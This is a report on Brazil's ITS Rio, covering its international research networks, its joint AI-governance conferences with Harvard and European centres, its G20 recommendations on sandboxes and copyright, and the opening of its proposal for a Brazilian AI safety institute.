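# ITS Rio's international networks and its role as a Global South voice in AI governance

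## ITS Rio and the Global Network of Internet and Society Research Centers

The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) is an independent non-profit in Brazil. It researches the legal, social, economic and cultural aspects of digital technology and argues for policies that protect privacy, free expression and access to knowledge. According to its mission page, ITS Rio also aims to win Brazil, its Latin American neighbours and the wider Global South a stronger say in international debates about technology and how to regulate it. Those debates increasingly concern AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that steer the development and use of artificial intelligence.

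The Global South is a loose name for the countries of Latin America, Africa and much of Asia, which have had less say than Europe and North America in setting technology rules. Some organisations prefer the term "majority world". The complaint behind ITS Rio's mission is common. Greater Internet Freedom's *GIF's Latest Advocacy Efforts* reports that a consortium objected to a draft text on digital policy because it overlooked the Global South's marginal place in internet governance.

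ITS Rio works in two kinds of international setting. One is multistakeholder governance, in which governments share decisions with business, academia and civil society. Internet bodies often also include the "technical community", the engineers and organisations that keep the network running. The other is a forum of governments, the G20, whose members are nineteen large economies, the European Union and the African Union. Brazil chaired the G20 in 2024.

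Three people represent the institute abroad. Carlos Affonso Souza, a co-founder and director, is a law professor at Rio de Janeiro State University, and his World Economic Forum profile also lists posts at the University of Ottawa and Yale. Fabro Steibel, the executive director, has a doctorate from Leeds and is an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's research centre on internet and society, according to the World Economic Forum's *Fabro Steibel*. Celina Bottino, who directs projects, has a background in law in Rio, a master's degree in human rights from Harvard and experience as a researcher for Human Rights Watch in New York, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Celina Bottino*. All three have personal ties to northern universities, and some of ITS Rio's access abroad probably comes from those ties and would exist without any institutional membership.

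Funding from the Global North has also supported the Global South part of ITS Rio's mission. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro 2023* records a $167,900 grant, running from September 2023 to June 2025, for a debate on "technodiversity", the idea that technology can develop differently in different cultures. The foundation wanted prominent participants "especially from the Global South".

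### The network's origins and rules

ITS Rio's oldest and closest international tie is to the Global Network of Internet and Society Research Centers (the Network of Centers, or NoC). The network dates from a meeting at Harvard on 6–8 December 2012. The Berkman Center (now the Berkman Klein Center) and seven co-hosts brought together research centres from 22 countries on five continents, according to the centre's *Symposium on Internet-Driven Developments*. The MacArthur and Ford foundations supported the meeting.

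Of the eight hosts, three were in Cambridge, Massachusetts, two in Europe and one in Japan. Only the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore and the Center for Technology and Society at Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and research foundation, were in the Global South. ITS Rio was not a host, but it has a connection to the launch through Ronaldo Lemos, the liaison for FGV's centre, who later co-founded ITS Rio.

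The Network of Centers grew quickly, from 44 centres in one of its notices welcoming new members to 76 in a later notice. Digital Watch's *Network of Internet and Society Research Centres* gives an undated count of 63 academic centres and 15 affiliates. Under the rules in the network's *Network Participation*, academic centres that work mainly on internet and society join as "participating centers", while think tanks, policy-support bodies and other non-academic institutions can join as "affiliated participants". ITS Rio doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is an independent non-profit whose researchers hold posts at several universities. The network has evidently treated it as an academic centre, since ITS Rio has run the secretariat, a role that rotates only among participating centres.

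The Network of Centers' guiding principles appear as an annex to its *Roadmap 2017-18*. Members decide by "rough consensus", a term from internet engineering for broad agreement without a formal vote. The centres take turns as administrative lead, with allowance for differences in their resources. Each centre alone controls its research agenda. The network is independent of governments, political parties and economic interests, and it "does not take formal positions on policy issues".

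Because the network takes no positions, ITS Rio cannot present one on its behalf. When ITS Rio puts a proposal to a government or to the G20, the proposal carries only the authority of ITS Rio and any other centres that signed it. This was equally true while ITS Rio coordinated the network.

Members have easy access to one another. In February 2025 the secretariat opened a shared spreadsheet for centres planning panels at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations' annual multistakeholder meeting on internet policy, held that year in Norway. Bottino (2025) replied to the whole list, which reached research centres on several continents, to say that ITS Rio had entered its proposals and to invite colleagues to send suggestions or join a panel. This access gives an institute that wants to organise an international panel or a grant consortium a practical advantage over Brazilian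 organisations outside the network.

### ITS Rio's term as coordinator

The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin coordinated the network from 2012 to 2014, and the Nexa Center at the Politecnico di Torino from 2014 to 2016. ITS Rio came next and was the first coordinator from the Global South. The roadmap dates ITS Rio's term to 2017–2018, while ITS Rio writes that it took over the leadership in 2016 for two years. The two accounts are probably compatible. The roadmap describes the 2016 IGF, held that December, as past and a March 2017 summer school as upcoming. ITS Rio therefore seems to have taken over around the end of 2016, for a term that the network counted in calendar years from January.

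Up to then most of the network's activity had consisted of academics working with other academics. The roadmap's main idea was to turn outward, and it grouped the work into four areas:

- Internal collaboration. A working group would open members' fellowships to researchers from other centres, and the network would start a newsletter every two months and improve its website.
- Engagement and collaborative research. Centres would publish together and also work with policymakers, journalists, civil society groups and companies. Regional hubs came under this heading.
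- Shared knowledge. Plans included webinars, online courses, summer schools, and mentoring of new centres by established ones. In "learning calls", researchers with similar expertise would talk through open questions.
- Events. The network would hold side meetings at gatherings such as the IGF and bring all its members together again, five years after the first meeting.

HIIG's *Global network for internet research* lists the November 2017 symposium on AI and inclusion, which ITS Rio hosted in Rio, as an official network meeting.

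The roadmap's most interesting item for influencing policy was a "rapid response mechanism". When a pressing issue or a political opening arose in one country, a member could ask the others for quick contributions that policymakers could use. In the roadmap's example, a national parliament is debating a bill, and members in countries that have already tried a similar measure could send submissions explaining, from that experience, why it might do harm.

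The mechanism comes close to breaking the rule against taking positions, because the example has researchers arguing against a bill. It stays within the rule only if each centre writes in its own name. Separate letters could still have helped a centre involved in Brasília's politics a good deal, since a dozen of them from foreign universities may impress a committee more than a joint statement. But the roadmap is a plan, and it mostly describes what the network "could" or "might" do. It is evidence of how ITS Rio's term was meant to go, and it contains no case in which the mechanism changed a law.

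The roadmap listed six possible research topics: "Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence", the right to be forgotten, hate speech, encryption, the blocking of apps and websites, and blockchain. AI came first, though the order may not have been a ranking. At the start of 2017, nearly six years before the release of ChatGPT, the roadmap called research into algorithmic decisions a task that "could not be more urgent". But the network's first Global South coordinator began its work on AI by proposing that members join an American project, already led by the Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab.

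The regional hubs raise a similar question of balance. The roadmap names a Digital Asia Hub and a planned European hub, and suggests that other regions could follow, but does not name Latin America. Fifteen European institutes launched the European hub in October 2017, and it now has 58 institutions, according to HIIG. If most of those also belong to the global network, about half of the network's members are European.

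### The network in 2026

According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Armando Guio Español*, the network now has more than 100 academic institutions. Guio, a lawyer who has written on Colombia's AI strategy, is its executive director. The network's administration has moved away from the member centres. Around 2024 the Datasphere Initiative, a data-governance group that had just joined, named the Swiss-based Digital Hub Association as coordinator. In *Global Network of Internet & Society Centers*, a member of the network's leadership says it has "its own independent hub" for the first time. A standing secretariat spares the centres from taking turns running the network, but it also gives a centre like ITS Rio fewer chances to set the agenda as coordinator.

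In April 2025, Guio told members that geopolitical tension had limited, and in some cases compromised, their centres' funding. Guio also announced a series of internal calls led by members of the executive committee. De Martin (2025), co-director of the Turin centre, convened the first call, which was on academic freedom.

Recruitment continued all the same. Guio Espanol (2026), in *Welcoming New Centers to the Global Network of Internet and Society Centers!*, announced five additions on 4 March 2026:

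| New member | Country | Work described in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Digital Society, Universitas Gadjah Mada | Indonesia | Cyberdemocracy, human oversight of AI, green technology |
| Policy Innovation Lab, Stellenbosch University | South Africa | AI tools and training for the public sector |
| Center for Interdisciplinary Studies of Law and Policy, Kyoto University | Japan | Legal frameworks that foster innovation |
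| Bernard Center, George Washington University | United States | Technology under US law, including AI |
| Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York University | United States | Harms from social media, AI and online gaming |

Four of the five work on AI, and two are in the Global South. ITS Rio is therefore one of a growing number of members from the Global South with AI expertise, and it could not plausibly claim to know some of these members' regions better than they do.

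The network's day-to-day ties are loose. In 2026, the Network of Centers mailing list has carried mostly event announcements, calls for papers and job notices, along with a March learning call on the European Union's Digital Services Act. In mid-2026, members found that several of them would be in Geneva for United Nations meetings on AI and the information society. One proposed coffee, and Guio, signing as Armando (2026), agreed.

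ITS Rio probably still had a seat on the executive committee in 2025, but a seat in 2026 is unconfirmed. Souza's undated World Economic Forum profile lists him as a member. The profile probably describes his position between 2020 and 2022, because it mentions a current network project on the ethics of digitalisation, which HIIG dates to a two-year run from August 2020. In May 2025, De Martin copied nine people into an email about the committee-led calls, including Guio, several well-known figures from the founding centres, and Souza, Bottino and Steibel. That looks like a committee list, with ITS Rio heavily represented, though being copied into an email is weak evidence of a formal seat. Under the network's rules, the committee consists of liaisons from the founding centres, and ITS Rio was not a host in 2012. Lemos's move from FGV or the institute's term as coordinator could explain the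 exception.

ITS Rio has remained active in the network. *IGF 2025 Open Forum 44 Academic Networks Role in Inclusive Internet Governance* (2025), the Internet Governance Forum's programme entry for the network's session, lists Steibel as one of five speakers.

### The Global Network Initiative

ITS Rio is also a member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance concerned with privacy and free expression online. GNI's *Who We Are* describes four constituencies with "equal voice": academics, civil society, companies and investors. GNI's *Join GNI* explains that company members commit to carrying out the GNI Principles in their own businesses. The alliance also engages in collective advocacy, so it can take a side on a government's or a company's conduct, which the Network of Centers may not do. Membership gives ITS Rio a recognised voice in a forum where technology companies have accepted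 obligations.

When the Global Network Initiative (GNI) announced ITS Rio as a civil society member, it repeated the institute's Global South mission. In the announcement, Souza spoke of "building bridges and connecting different perspectives" and offered Brazil's multistakeholder approach to internet regulation as experience others could use, but he did not claim to represent anyone. *GNI Welcomes New Members* reports that two other Brazilian organizations, InternetLab and Data Privacy Brasil, also joined. More than a third of GNI's members are based in the majority world, by its own count.

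ITS Rio's classification also varies by forum. It counts as an academic centre in one network and as civil society in the other, and the 2025 IGF entry listed Steibel, like every other speaker on the panel, under "technical community". Multistakeholder bodies use such categories to make sure that each group has a say, but an organisation that does both research and advocacy, as ITS Rio does, can fit several of them. Membership records are good evidence of the categories under which ITS Rio has taken part and whom it could meet there. They contain no vote or delegation by which Brazilians, let alone people elsewhere in the Global South, chose ITS Rio to speak for them, and they don't show whether anyone changed a policy after hearing it. Evidence on either point has to come from the work that ITS Rio and its partners produced together.

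## Joint AI research and conferences with Harvard and European centres

The first large AI collaboration between ITS Rio and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center was a symposium they organised in Rio in 2017. They continued working together under a Norwegian grant, with BI Norwegian Business School as a third partner. Since 2024 the European Union has funded a wider project that links Europe with Latin America.

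### The 2017 symposium on AI and inclusion

ITS Rio and the Berkman Klein Center organised the Global Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion on behalf of the Network of Centers. It took place at Rio's Museum of Tomorrow from 8 to 10 November 2017. According to ITS Rio's *Global Symposium*, the funders were the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, Canada's International Development Research Centre and the Open Society Foundations. The organisers worried that AI would widen inequalities, because poor communities, women, young people, ethnic minorities and people with disabilities often have less access to the technology and less say in its design.

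The Berkman Klein Center's *IDRC Global Symposium on AI & Inclusion Outputs* (2018) lists over 170 attendees from more than 40 countries. The center's shorter summary, *Charting a Roadmap to Ensure AI Benefits All*, lists about 170 people from "more than 20 nations". Both statements can be true, but the number of countries is clearly rough.

Souza opened the first day by asking participants to consider AI's opportunities as well as its dangers, and to pay attention to developing countries, which richer ones tend to overshadow. Lemos and Sandra Cortesi of the Berkman Klein Center then presented participants' answers to a survey taken before the meeting. Participants most wanted to find collaborators, hear about new projects and learn the state of research around the world. The Berkman Klein Center compiled and published the results, which were meant to inform the Canadian funder's research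 agenda on AI and human development.

Those results are mainly questions, which the compilers gathered from the sessions and group activities and sorted into a matrix. Its four columns show when in an AI system's life a question matters (design, development, deployment or evaluation), and its five rows show what type of intervention could address it. The table gives a paraphrase of one question from each row.

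| Type of intervention | Stage | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Defining and framing | Evaluation | Is global data mining a form of digital colonialism? |
| Bridge-building and infrastructure | Deployment | Can small companies in the Global South compete with near-monopolies from the North? |
| Educating | Design | Who will train the trainers in developing countries? |
| Policy-making | Development | Should a tax on AI development address job losses in developing countries' primary industries? |
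| Tool-building | Deployment | What AI applications can southern businesses offer that northern ones cannot? |

One question was how users' expectations differ between the Global South and the Global North, and how AI design can accommodate the difference. The compilers put it under design, a stage that includes choosing a tool's intended audience. A company that learns what Brazilian or Kenyan users expect only after launch has already made many of the important choices. They put it in the bridge-building row because designers cannot answer it alone and need lasting contact with users and researchers elsewhere. A related question, on how to design AI that works where data are scarce, is under tool-building because engineers could respond to it with a new technique. The compilers also named geographical differences in expectations as a subject that researchers from several regions should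 study together.

The matrix cell combining "defining and framing" with design held the most questions, though not a majority. They included what inclusion means, how AI's biases compare with human ones, and whether social problems should have technical solutions. The Berkman Klein Center attributed this pattern to the "academic bent" of the audience. Such questions are useful for planning research, but most would be of little use to a ministry drafting a rule. The more practical questions often concerned the concentration of companies and resources in the North, the design of tools together with their users, and ways to audit algorithms for fairness.

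The compilers listed people with physical disabilities, the technology industry, and China, India and other large non-Western countries among the perspectives that needed more research.

### Inclusion or self-determination

Critics at the symposium also objected to its theme of "inclusion" because it leaves excluded communities to do the work of being included. Others build the system and set the agenda, and the communities must then turn up, explain themselves and fit in. The critics argued that inviting more people to global discussions, or "throwing money" at engineers from excluded groups, does not change who has control. Their alternative was self-determination, in which communities drive the discussion and deployment of the AI that affects them.

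Nishant Shah, a co-founder of the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, made a different criticism in a keynote. Shah argued that the phrase "AI and inclusion" treats inclusion as a settled good that people can simply add to a technology. One of Shah's examples was a scheme in India that trained upper-caste women as midwives but created a new form of exclusion when they refused to treat lower-caste women.

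The idea of self-determination works well as a criticism of conferences, including this one, but it is harder to put into practice. Control over AI takes computing power, data and money, and participants were unsure whether the Global South should build its own infrastructure or rely on what the North has built. A community that rents everything from a foreign company has limited control however well it organises. The case of Shah's midwives raises another problem, since a community that governs itself can still shut out its weaker members. The Berkman Klein Center left the matter partly open, describing self-determination as either an alternative to inclusion or an amendment to it.

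### From Rio to the Internet Governance Forum

Five weeks later, on 18 December 2017, ITS Rio took the results to the Internet Governance Forum in Geneva, in a session it ran with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University, Delhi. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Bottino, 2017) records that about 110 people attended. Bottino organised the session and Souza moderated it. The speakers were Chinmayi Arun from the Delhi centre, Malavika Jayaram of the Digital Asia Hub, and Cortesi and Urs Gasser from Harvard.

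Arun chose the question about users' expectations as the most exciting. According to the transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2017* (2017), Arun compared AI with the internet, whose architecture came largely from the North and had caused particular problems in the South. With AI, Arun said, researchers could still bring southern needs into the architecture early. Jayaram discussed the other main idea from Rio, people's right to decide how AI systems represent them.

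An audience member from an Indian organisation objected that the questions assumed a market. The participant said that getting young people from the Global South to design products or join the global economy would not amount to a Global South perspective, but that letting local people decide how to use AI and climate data to plan their farming might. Another participant, from the Internet Society in Switzerland, asked what people were supposed to be included in when a few very rich companies own the technology. Parminder Singh, also in the audience, asked how anyone could discuss inclusion "without mentioning the word regulation". Singh argued that users had no more power over AI companies than they had had over the design of Facebook or Google.

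One panellist replied that the questions reflected who had been in Rio and how AI was already developing, and accepted that others might be missing. Critics from the Global South were heard at the session, and Bottino's report, which the organisers filed, includes the objections about markets and ownership. It leaves out Singh's point about regulation, which was the strongest demand for state action. Its next steps focus on participatory design, technical standards and the involvement of young people.

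### The Triple Partnership for Responsible AI

The Triple Partnership for Responsible AI (3AI) brought ITS Rio and the Berkman Klein Center together with the Nordic Centre for Internet and Society at BI Norwegian Business School. The Research Council of Norway, which funded it, records two research questions:

- How can researchers, students and community organisers around the world work together to understand AI's impact on different groups, countries and settings?
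- How can academic knowledge help decision-makers in government and business ensure that AI serves the social good?

Both questions are about how to cooperate and pass on knowledge, and the project answered them mostly by holding meetings. The funding helps explain why, since the grant came from INTPART, a scheme that covers exchange visits, workshops, courses and the planning of research, according to the University of Oslo. INTPART's overall aim is to develop world-class research and education in Norway, according to a Research Council of Norway review of the scheme.

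According to the Research Council, the partners organised four international conferences with more than 250 participants, four panels at other organisations' conferences, and more than ten further events. BI also created an executive course on responsible AI, which attracted about 50 students from Norwegian companies and public bodies. The Research Council's record does not credit ITS Rio with a part in the course.

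The first workshop, in June 2021, compared AI regulation in the European Union, the United States and Brazil. The 3AI project's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* (2021) summarises the talks. Jessica Fjeld and Adam Nagy of Harvard presented a study of 36 documents on AI principles. The documents shared eight themes, including privacy and accountability. Most came from North America, Europe and East Asia, and none from Africa had met the study's definition, so Fjeld and Nagy declined to call the agreement a global consensus.

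Bottino and Souza covered Brazil. Bottino explained that the government's consultation on a national AI strategy had drawn more than a thousand contributions, most of them from individuals. Souza reported frustration that little of this had reached the final text, which read to Souza like an "academic product", without a clear budget or implementation plan. ITS Rio had taken part in the process by giving the government a comparative study of other countries' strategies. This informed, critical account of Brazilian policy-making is the clearest example from 3AI of something ITS Rio could offer that its northern partners probably could not.

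After BI Norwegian Business School's three-day *3AI Workshop* in Oslo in June 2022, the partners met in Rio from 19 to 23 September for the Global Summit on Responsible AI.

BI Norwegian Business School's *Global Summit on Responsible AI in Rio* describes several sessions of the summit, which ITS Rio hosted. Janaina Costa of ITS Rio moderated a panel on asymmetries between the Global North and South. The speakers were two Brazilians, one from a university and one from a law firm; Shaun Pather from the University of the Western Cape in South Africa; and BI's Christoph Lutz. Lutz spoke about inequalities in AI access, skills and results.

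Another panel covered regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new technology under a regulator's supervision. It included Guio, Kari Laumann of Norway's data protection authority, Miriam Wimmer of Brazil's, and Lorrayne Porciuncula of the Datasphere Initiative. Of the sessions BI describes, this one could most directly influence policy, because two of its speakers worked for regulators. BI reports "rich discussions" but no decision or joint plan by the two authorities.

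Later that year 3AI returned to the Internet Governance Forum for a town hall on inclusive AI regulation. The session consisted of four talks of about nine minutes each, by speakers from different countries and backgrounds, followed by open discussion (Internet Governance Forum, *IGF 2022 Day 4 Town Hall #55 Inclusive AI regulation*, 2022).

### Generative AI at Harvard, and the missing joint papers

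The partners' next large meeting was on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The Berkman Klein Center's *Co-Designing Generative Futures* reports that 93 people from six continents met at Harvard on 17–19 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. They discussed the technology's opportunities and risks and looked for research they could do together.

ITS Rio's influence on the meeting is uncertain. The Berkman Klein Center's project page describes the wider project as jointly led by Berkman Klein, BI, ITS Rio and a think tank at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). But BI Norwegian Business School's *Workshop and Conference* names Harvard staff and Cortesi, who also worked at BI, as the main organisers, with substantial help from two BI researchers. It mentions ITS Rio only as a partner institution. Souza and Steibel attended the meeting.

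A collection of essays followed. The contributors named on Harvard's project page include Petra Molnar, who wrote about the surveillance of migrants; Sameer Hinduja, who wrote about online harassment; and Alexa Hasse, who wrote about social relationships. All of those named had Harvard affiliations, and none came from ITS Rio. Even the piece on what Latin American governments should do about generative AI was by Elisabeth Sylvan of the Berkman Klein Center and Guio, then a Harvard affiliate.

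The Research Council's record of 3AI's results lists no joint research papers by ITS Rio and its partners, and gives no figures for the exchanges of students and young researchers that the partners had proposed. The documented output of 3AI is mainly events, essays and BI's course. This fits what INTPART funds, but it means ITS Rio's contribution is largely hosting, moderating and speaking, which give others less to cite or test than a paper would.

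### HEMISPHERES

Towards the end of 3AI, BI and other partners applied for European money to "sustain and amplify" its impact. According to the Research Council, the application was for a Jean Monnet network, part of the EU's Erasmus+ education programme. It brought together 12 higher education institutions and the Network of Centers to compare research and teaching on technology regulation in Europe and Latin America.

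HEMISPHERES is almost certainly the result. It has the same type of grant, the same two regions and 13 institutions, and it began on 1 November 2024, according to the Universidad Católica del Uruguay's *Hemispheres Digital. Connecting Europe and Latin America and the Caribbean*. TUM coordinates it. The project therefore grew at least partly out of 3AI, though it is much larger and covers online platforms, privacy and young people's use of media as well as AI.

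ITS Rio is evidently a partner. The programme it published for the project's public forum in Rio on 1 June 2026 scheduled Bottino and Sérgio Branco to open the day, João Victor Archegas to speak for the AI working group, and Souza to moderate a panel on digital markets. BI's Christian Fieseler, who had taken part in 3AI, was to close the forum.

The project's main idea reverses the "Brussels effect", which 3AI had discussed in 2021. This is the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad because foreign companies must follow them to access the European market. At the first 3AI workshop, Sebastian Schwemer of the University of Copenhagen described how the EU's proposed AI law would reach providers outside Europe. The Rio programme instead included a panel on what the EU could learn from Latin America and the Caribbean, with a speaker from the Brazilian president's communications office.

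The idea came from a policy brief that Gómez Ayerbe announced to the Network of Centers in September 2025 (Gómez Ayerbe, 2025, *HEMISPHERES*). Its examples include regulatory sandboxes in Brazil and Colombia and Plan Ceibal, Uruguay's programme for technology in schools. Gómez Ayerbe, who coordinates the project at TUM, credited TUM's think tank and the network's secretariat, with special thanks to Guio, but did not credit ITS Rio. The brief is therefore evidence of a partner's interest in Latin American experience, not of ITS Rio's own research.

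There is a practical reason to look in both directions. TUM's *HEMISPHERES* explains that Latin American governments short of money and staff often adopt foreign rules wholesale, which can lead to a poor fit and weak enforcement. Yet TUM also presents the project as a chance to shape Latin American policy around values "at the core of the EU", so the project's stated purpose reverses the Brussels effect less fully than the partners' panel titles do.

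By mid-2026 HEMISPHERES had held two annual forums, in Germany and Rio, and published a first series of papers. UIC Barcelona's *The European project HEMISPHERES focuses on public policies and regulation* (2025) mentions a third forum planned for Colombia in 2027. UIC Barcelona's *A HEMISPHERES project report proposes a federal network for digital governance* (2026) summarises the most ambitious publication, the *Policy Innovation Blueprint*. The Blueprint proposes a "Centre of Centres", a permanent network of universities, research centres and policy laboratories in both regions that would not depend on temporary projects. The network would track how governments apply their digital rules, collect comparable data, and involve young people, small businesses and under-represented groups earlier in decisions. UIC Barcelona does not report that any government or funder has agreed to the proposal.

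### What the attendance figures measure

These meetings are good evidence that the collaboration lasted. ITS Rio and its partners kept finding funding and reasons to meet for almost nine years, and more than 60 people attended the Rio forum in 2026.

They are weaker evidence of how widely the conversation spread. The 93 people at Harvard make up more than a third of 3AI's conference total if that total was close to 250, and the Research Council does not say whether someone who attended twice counts twice. BI's account of the 2022 Rio summit names 17 people, eight of whom are also on Harvard's list for May 2023, including Souza, Guio and four researchers from BI. None of the Brazilian or South African speakers from the panel on North-South asymmetries is on the Harvard list. BI's account exaggerates the overlap because it concentrates on its own staff, but it suggests that a core group travelled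 between meetings while many local speakers took part only in Rio.

To measure learning, the 2017 organisers could have followed their pre-symposium survey with another some months later, asking participants whether they had found a collaborator or changed a research plan. Policy influence is harder to trace because it would require evidence that a draft law or an official's decision changed after one of these meetings. The HEMISPHERES partners find it difficult to determine how governments are applying existing rules on AI, data protection and platforms, so they can hardly establish whether a panel in Rio or Cambridge altered any of those rules.

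## Policy proposals for the G20 and for a Brazilian AI institute

ITS Rio has argued for specific AI policies before international audiences in two reports. It prepared the first, addressed to the G20, with German partners in 2024. The second, from 2025, proposes a Brazilian AI Safety and Opportunities Institute (AISO). ITS Rio wrote it with support from the Brazilian Center for International Relations (CEBRI), a think tank.

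### The AI20 conference and its recommendations

"AI20: Artificial Intelligence in a Global Context" was a one-day public conference in Rio on 18 July 2024. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Artificial Intelligence in a Global Context* (2024) lists the organisers as ITS Rio, the Leibniz Institute, HIIG in Berlin and the German Centre for Research and Innovation São Paulo. The German Ministry of Education and Research supported the work. ITS Rio described the event only as taking place "within the framework of the G20 in Brazil", although the name AI20 resembles T20, the G20's official forum for think tanks.

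The resulting report, ITS Rio's *AI20* (2024), appeared on 29 August, less than three months before the G20 leaders met in Rio. Mazin, Sylvan and colleagues (2024), in *AI20*, summarise their advice in five points:

1. An overview of the challenges and opportunities of regulatory sandboxes, with examples.
2. The G20 should treat AI that serves the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as "Public Interest AI".
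3. Governments should use AI to simplify and summarise state documents, so that more people can deal with public institutions.
4. There should be a new global conference on copyright and AI.
5. The G20 should agree that an AI system can neither be the author of a work nor hold copyright in it.

The first point is a survey, and the second is mostly about terminology. The last two would require decisions that G20 leaders could have written into a communiqué.

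### Regulatory sandboxes in the public interest

ITS Rio and its partners discussed regulatory sandboxes, or supervised trials of new technology, at their 2022 summit in Rio. The AI20 contributors later gave detailed advice on them. They define a sandbox as a trial in which the regulator changes some rules to learn about the product, the rules or both.

Their examples include an entirely virtual sandbox run by Poland's financial regulator, where a faulty payment service cannot harm real customers. Polish energy companies with innovative projects can apply for a three-year exemption from some requirements and operate in the real market. Rio's city government tested drones that carry drinks to beach kiosks on one route over the sea. In 2023 the French parliament let police experiment with automated video surveillance that looks for "suspicious" events, despite criticism from human rights groups.

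Results so far are mixed, even in finance, where regulators first welcomed the idea. A sandbox can lower a company's legal costs and reveal dangers before a product reaches the public. It can also suspend protections that people need, leave victims without a remedy, favour the companies that take part, and move political decisions into private talks between regulators and industry. Mazin and colleagues therefore propose eight steps for running one in the public interest:

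1. Define the public-interest goal.
2. Limit the test's duration, location and technologies, and the rules it affects.
3. Set indicators for judging the results and appoint an independent review team.
4. Announce at the start when the public can comment. If trade secrets prevent openness, add a public advocate to the review team, for example.
5. Identify possible harms, and settle who is liable and how victims can obtain redress.
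6. Let all companies with similar applications join.
7. License the improved technology to others, so that the participants don't gain an unfair lead.
8. Publish a final assessment that covers failures as well as successes.

The contributors admit that such requirements are "fundamentally at odds with the idea of sandboxes", because a sandbox is supposed to simplify the rules. A company joins to get relief from regulation, but these conditions would make it let competitors into the same test and then license its improved technology to them. If the conditions burden companies more than the relief helps them, companies will stay away and the regulator will learn nothing. Defining a goal and publishing an assessment cause less difficulty because the regulator does most of that work.

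The report proposes two ways to ease the conflict. Regulators could standardise good practice through an international network, which should make the conditions cheaper to meet. They could also require stronger safeguards for tests that affect people's rights more, so a virtual payments trial would need far fewer safeguards than police cameras in a public square. The second idea is more convincing, although regulators would still have to decide where to set each threshold. Neither idea gives a company much reason to share an improved model with its rivals.

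### Public documents and copyright

The proposals on public information are meant to advance Sustainable Development Goal 16, which covers access to justice and accountable institutions. AI could read documents aloud to visually impaired people, make large archives easier to search, put legal jargon into plain language and monitor public spending. The two named examples, both Brazilian, are Serenata de Amor, which uses machine learning to flag suspicious government expenses, and ChatTCU, an AI assistant for staff at the federal audit court.

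In both cases a trained person can check the result, but a member of the public who relies on an AI summary of a benefit rule may be unable to notice a mistake. The contributors acknowledge that inaccuracies "may not be evident at first sight" and that a government could misuse such a system to spread false information. They recommend continuous monitoring but do not say who should do it.

Bottino was one of four contributors to the copyright chapter, along with Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa. They want the G20 to call on the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, to launch a diplomatic conference, a meeting where states negotiate treaties. The conference would propose amendments to the Berne Convention, the 1886 agreement under which member countries protect the works of one another's authors. Because copyright law differs between countries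 while AI companies operate across borders, the contributors fear that developers will seek out countries with convenient rules and neglect smaller markets.

The proposals would limit copyright in a work made with AI to the human contribution, so the product of a simple prompt would get no protection. They would make the provider of the tool liable if an output infringes someone's copyright, unless the user deliberately asked for the infringement. They would also give authors tools for keeping their works out of training data.

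Payment is harder to settle, because developers disclose too little about which works they have used. The chapter mentions direct payments to authors who register with AI companies, modelled on streaming platforms. It also mentions a global licence, which would be complex to manage. It leaves the choice to further international talks.

Amending the Berne Convention to do this would be difficult, because Article 27 requires a unanimous vote to change its main provisions. The chapter's two recent precedents, on books for blind readers and on genetic resources and traditional knowledge, are separate treaties, which countries can join without everyone else's agreement. A separate treaty on AI and copyright would probably be easier to achieve.

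### Which advice comes from Global South conditions

Most of the AI20 advice would suit Canada or Poland as well as Brazil. The table separates this general advice from the points that depend more on conditions in the Global South.

| Subject | Points tied to Global South conditions | Advice for any country |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | EU rules may not fit majority-world countries; local bodies may become dependent on dominant providers | The eight steps; stronger safeguards for riskier tests |
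| Public information | AI may handle some languages, dialects and cultural contexts badly | Plain-language summaries; continuous monitoring |
| Copyright | Developers may neglect smaller markets; data collection should respect communities' traditional ways of sharing knowledge | Human authorship; liability for providers; opt-outs for authors |

The division isn't perfect, since a small European country can also depend on a dominant provider or speak a language that AI handles badly. But these problems are more common in the Global South, where governments often have less money to correct them.

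Mazin and colleagues consider the sandbox article of the EU's AI Act a helpful legal model for other countries, for instance in coordinating several regulators. They also warn that a renewed "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to other countries, could be a problem for the majority world. They propose that EU regulators join the proposed network and share their experience with countries outside the EU. This would help those countries adapt the rules sensibly, but it would leave the EU as the main source of experience.

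The copyright chapter argues that AI tools should respect local context, culture and linguistic diversity, which requires diverse, high-quality training data. It also argues that authors should be able to withhold their work. These aims conflict more in smaller languages. A model can lose many English books and still have plenty to learn from, but in an Indigenous language with few digital texts, a handful of refusals could remove much of the available material. A community may still have good reasons to refuse. The chapter calls for a global conversation about how to balance these aims but proposes no rule for such cases.

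### The first wave of AI safety institutes

The AISO proposal is a response to a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute, which studies and tests advanced AI systems but usually has no power to regulate them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) uses "first wave" for the British, American and Japanese institutes. All three were technical government bodies with a specific safety mandate and no regulatory powers. They mainly did evaluations, testing what a model can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also did research, helped develop standards and cooperated with companies and other governments.

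ITS Rio's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* (2025) uses the term "first wave" for a larger group. In the full report, which CEBRI published, ITS Rio counts eight institutions, adding those of Singapore, Canada, France, South Korea and the European Union. These institutions vary more than ITS Rio's description of the first wave suggests. The EU's AI Office enforces a law, South Korea's institute is a consortium that includes companies, and France's brings existing agencies together without a new legal structure.

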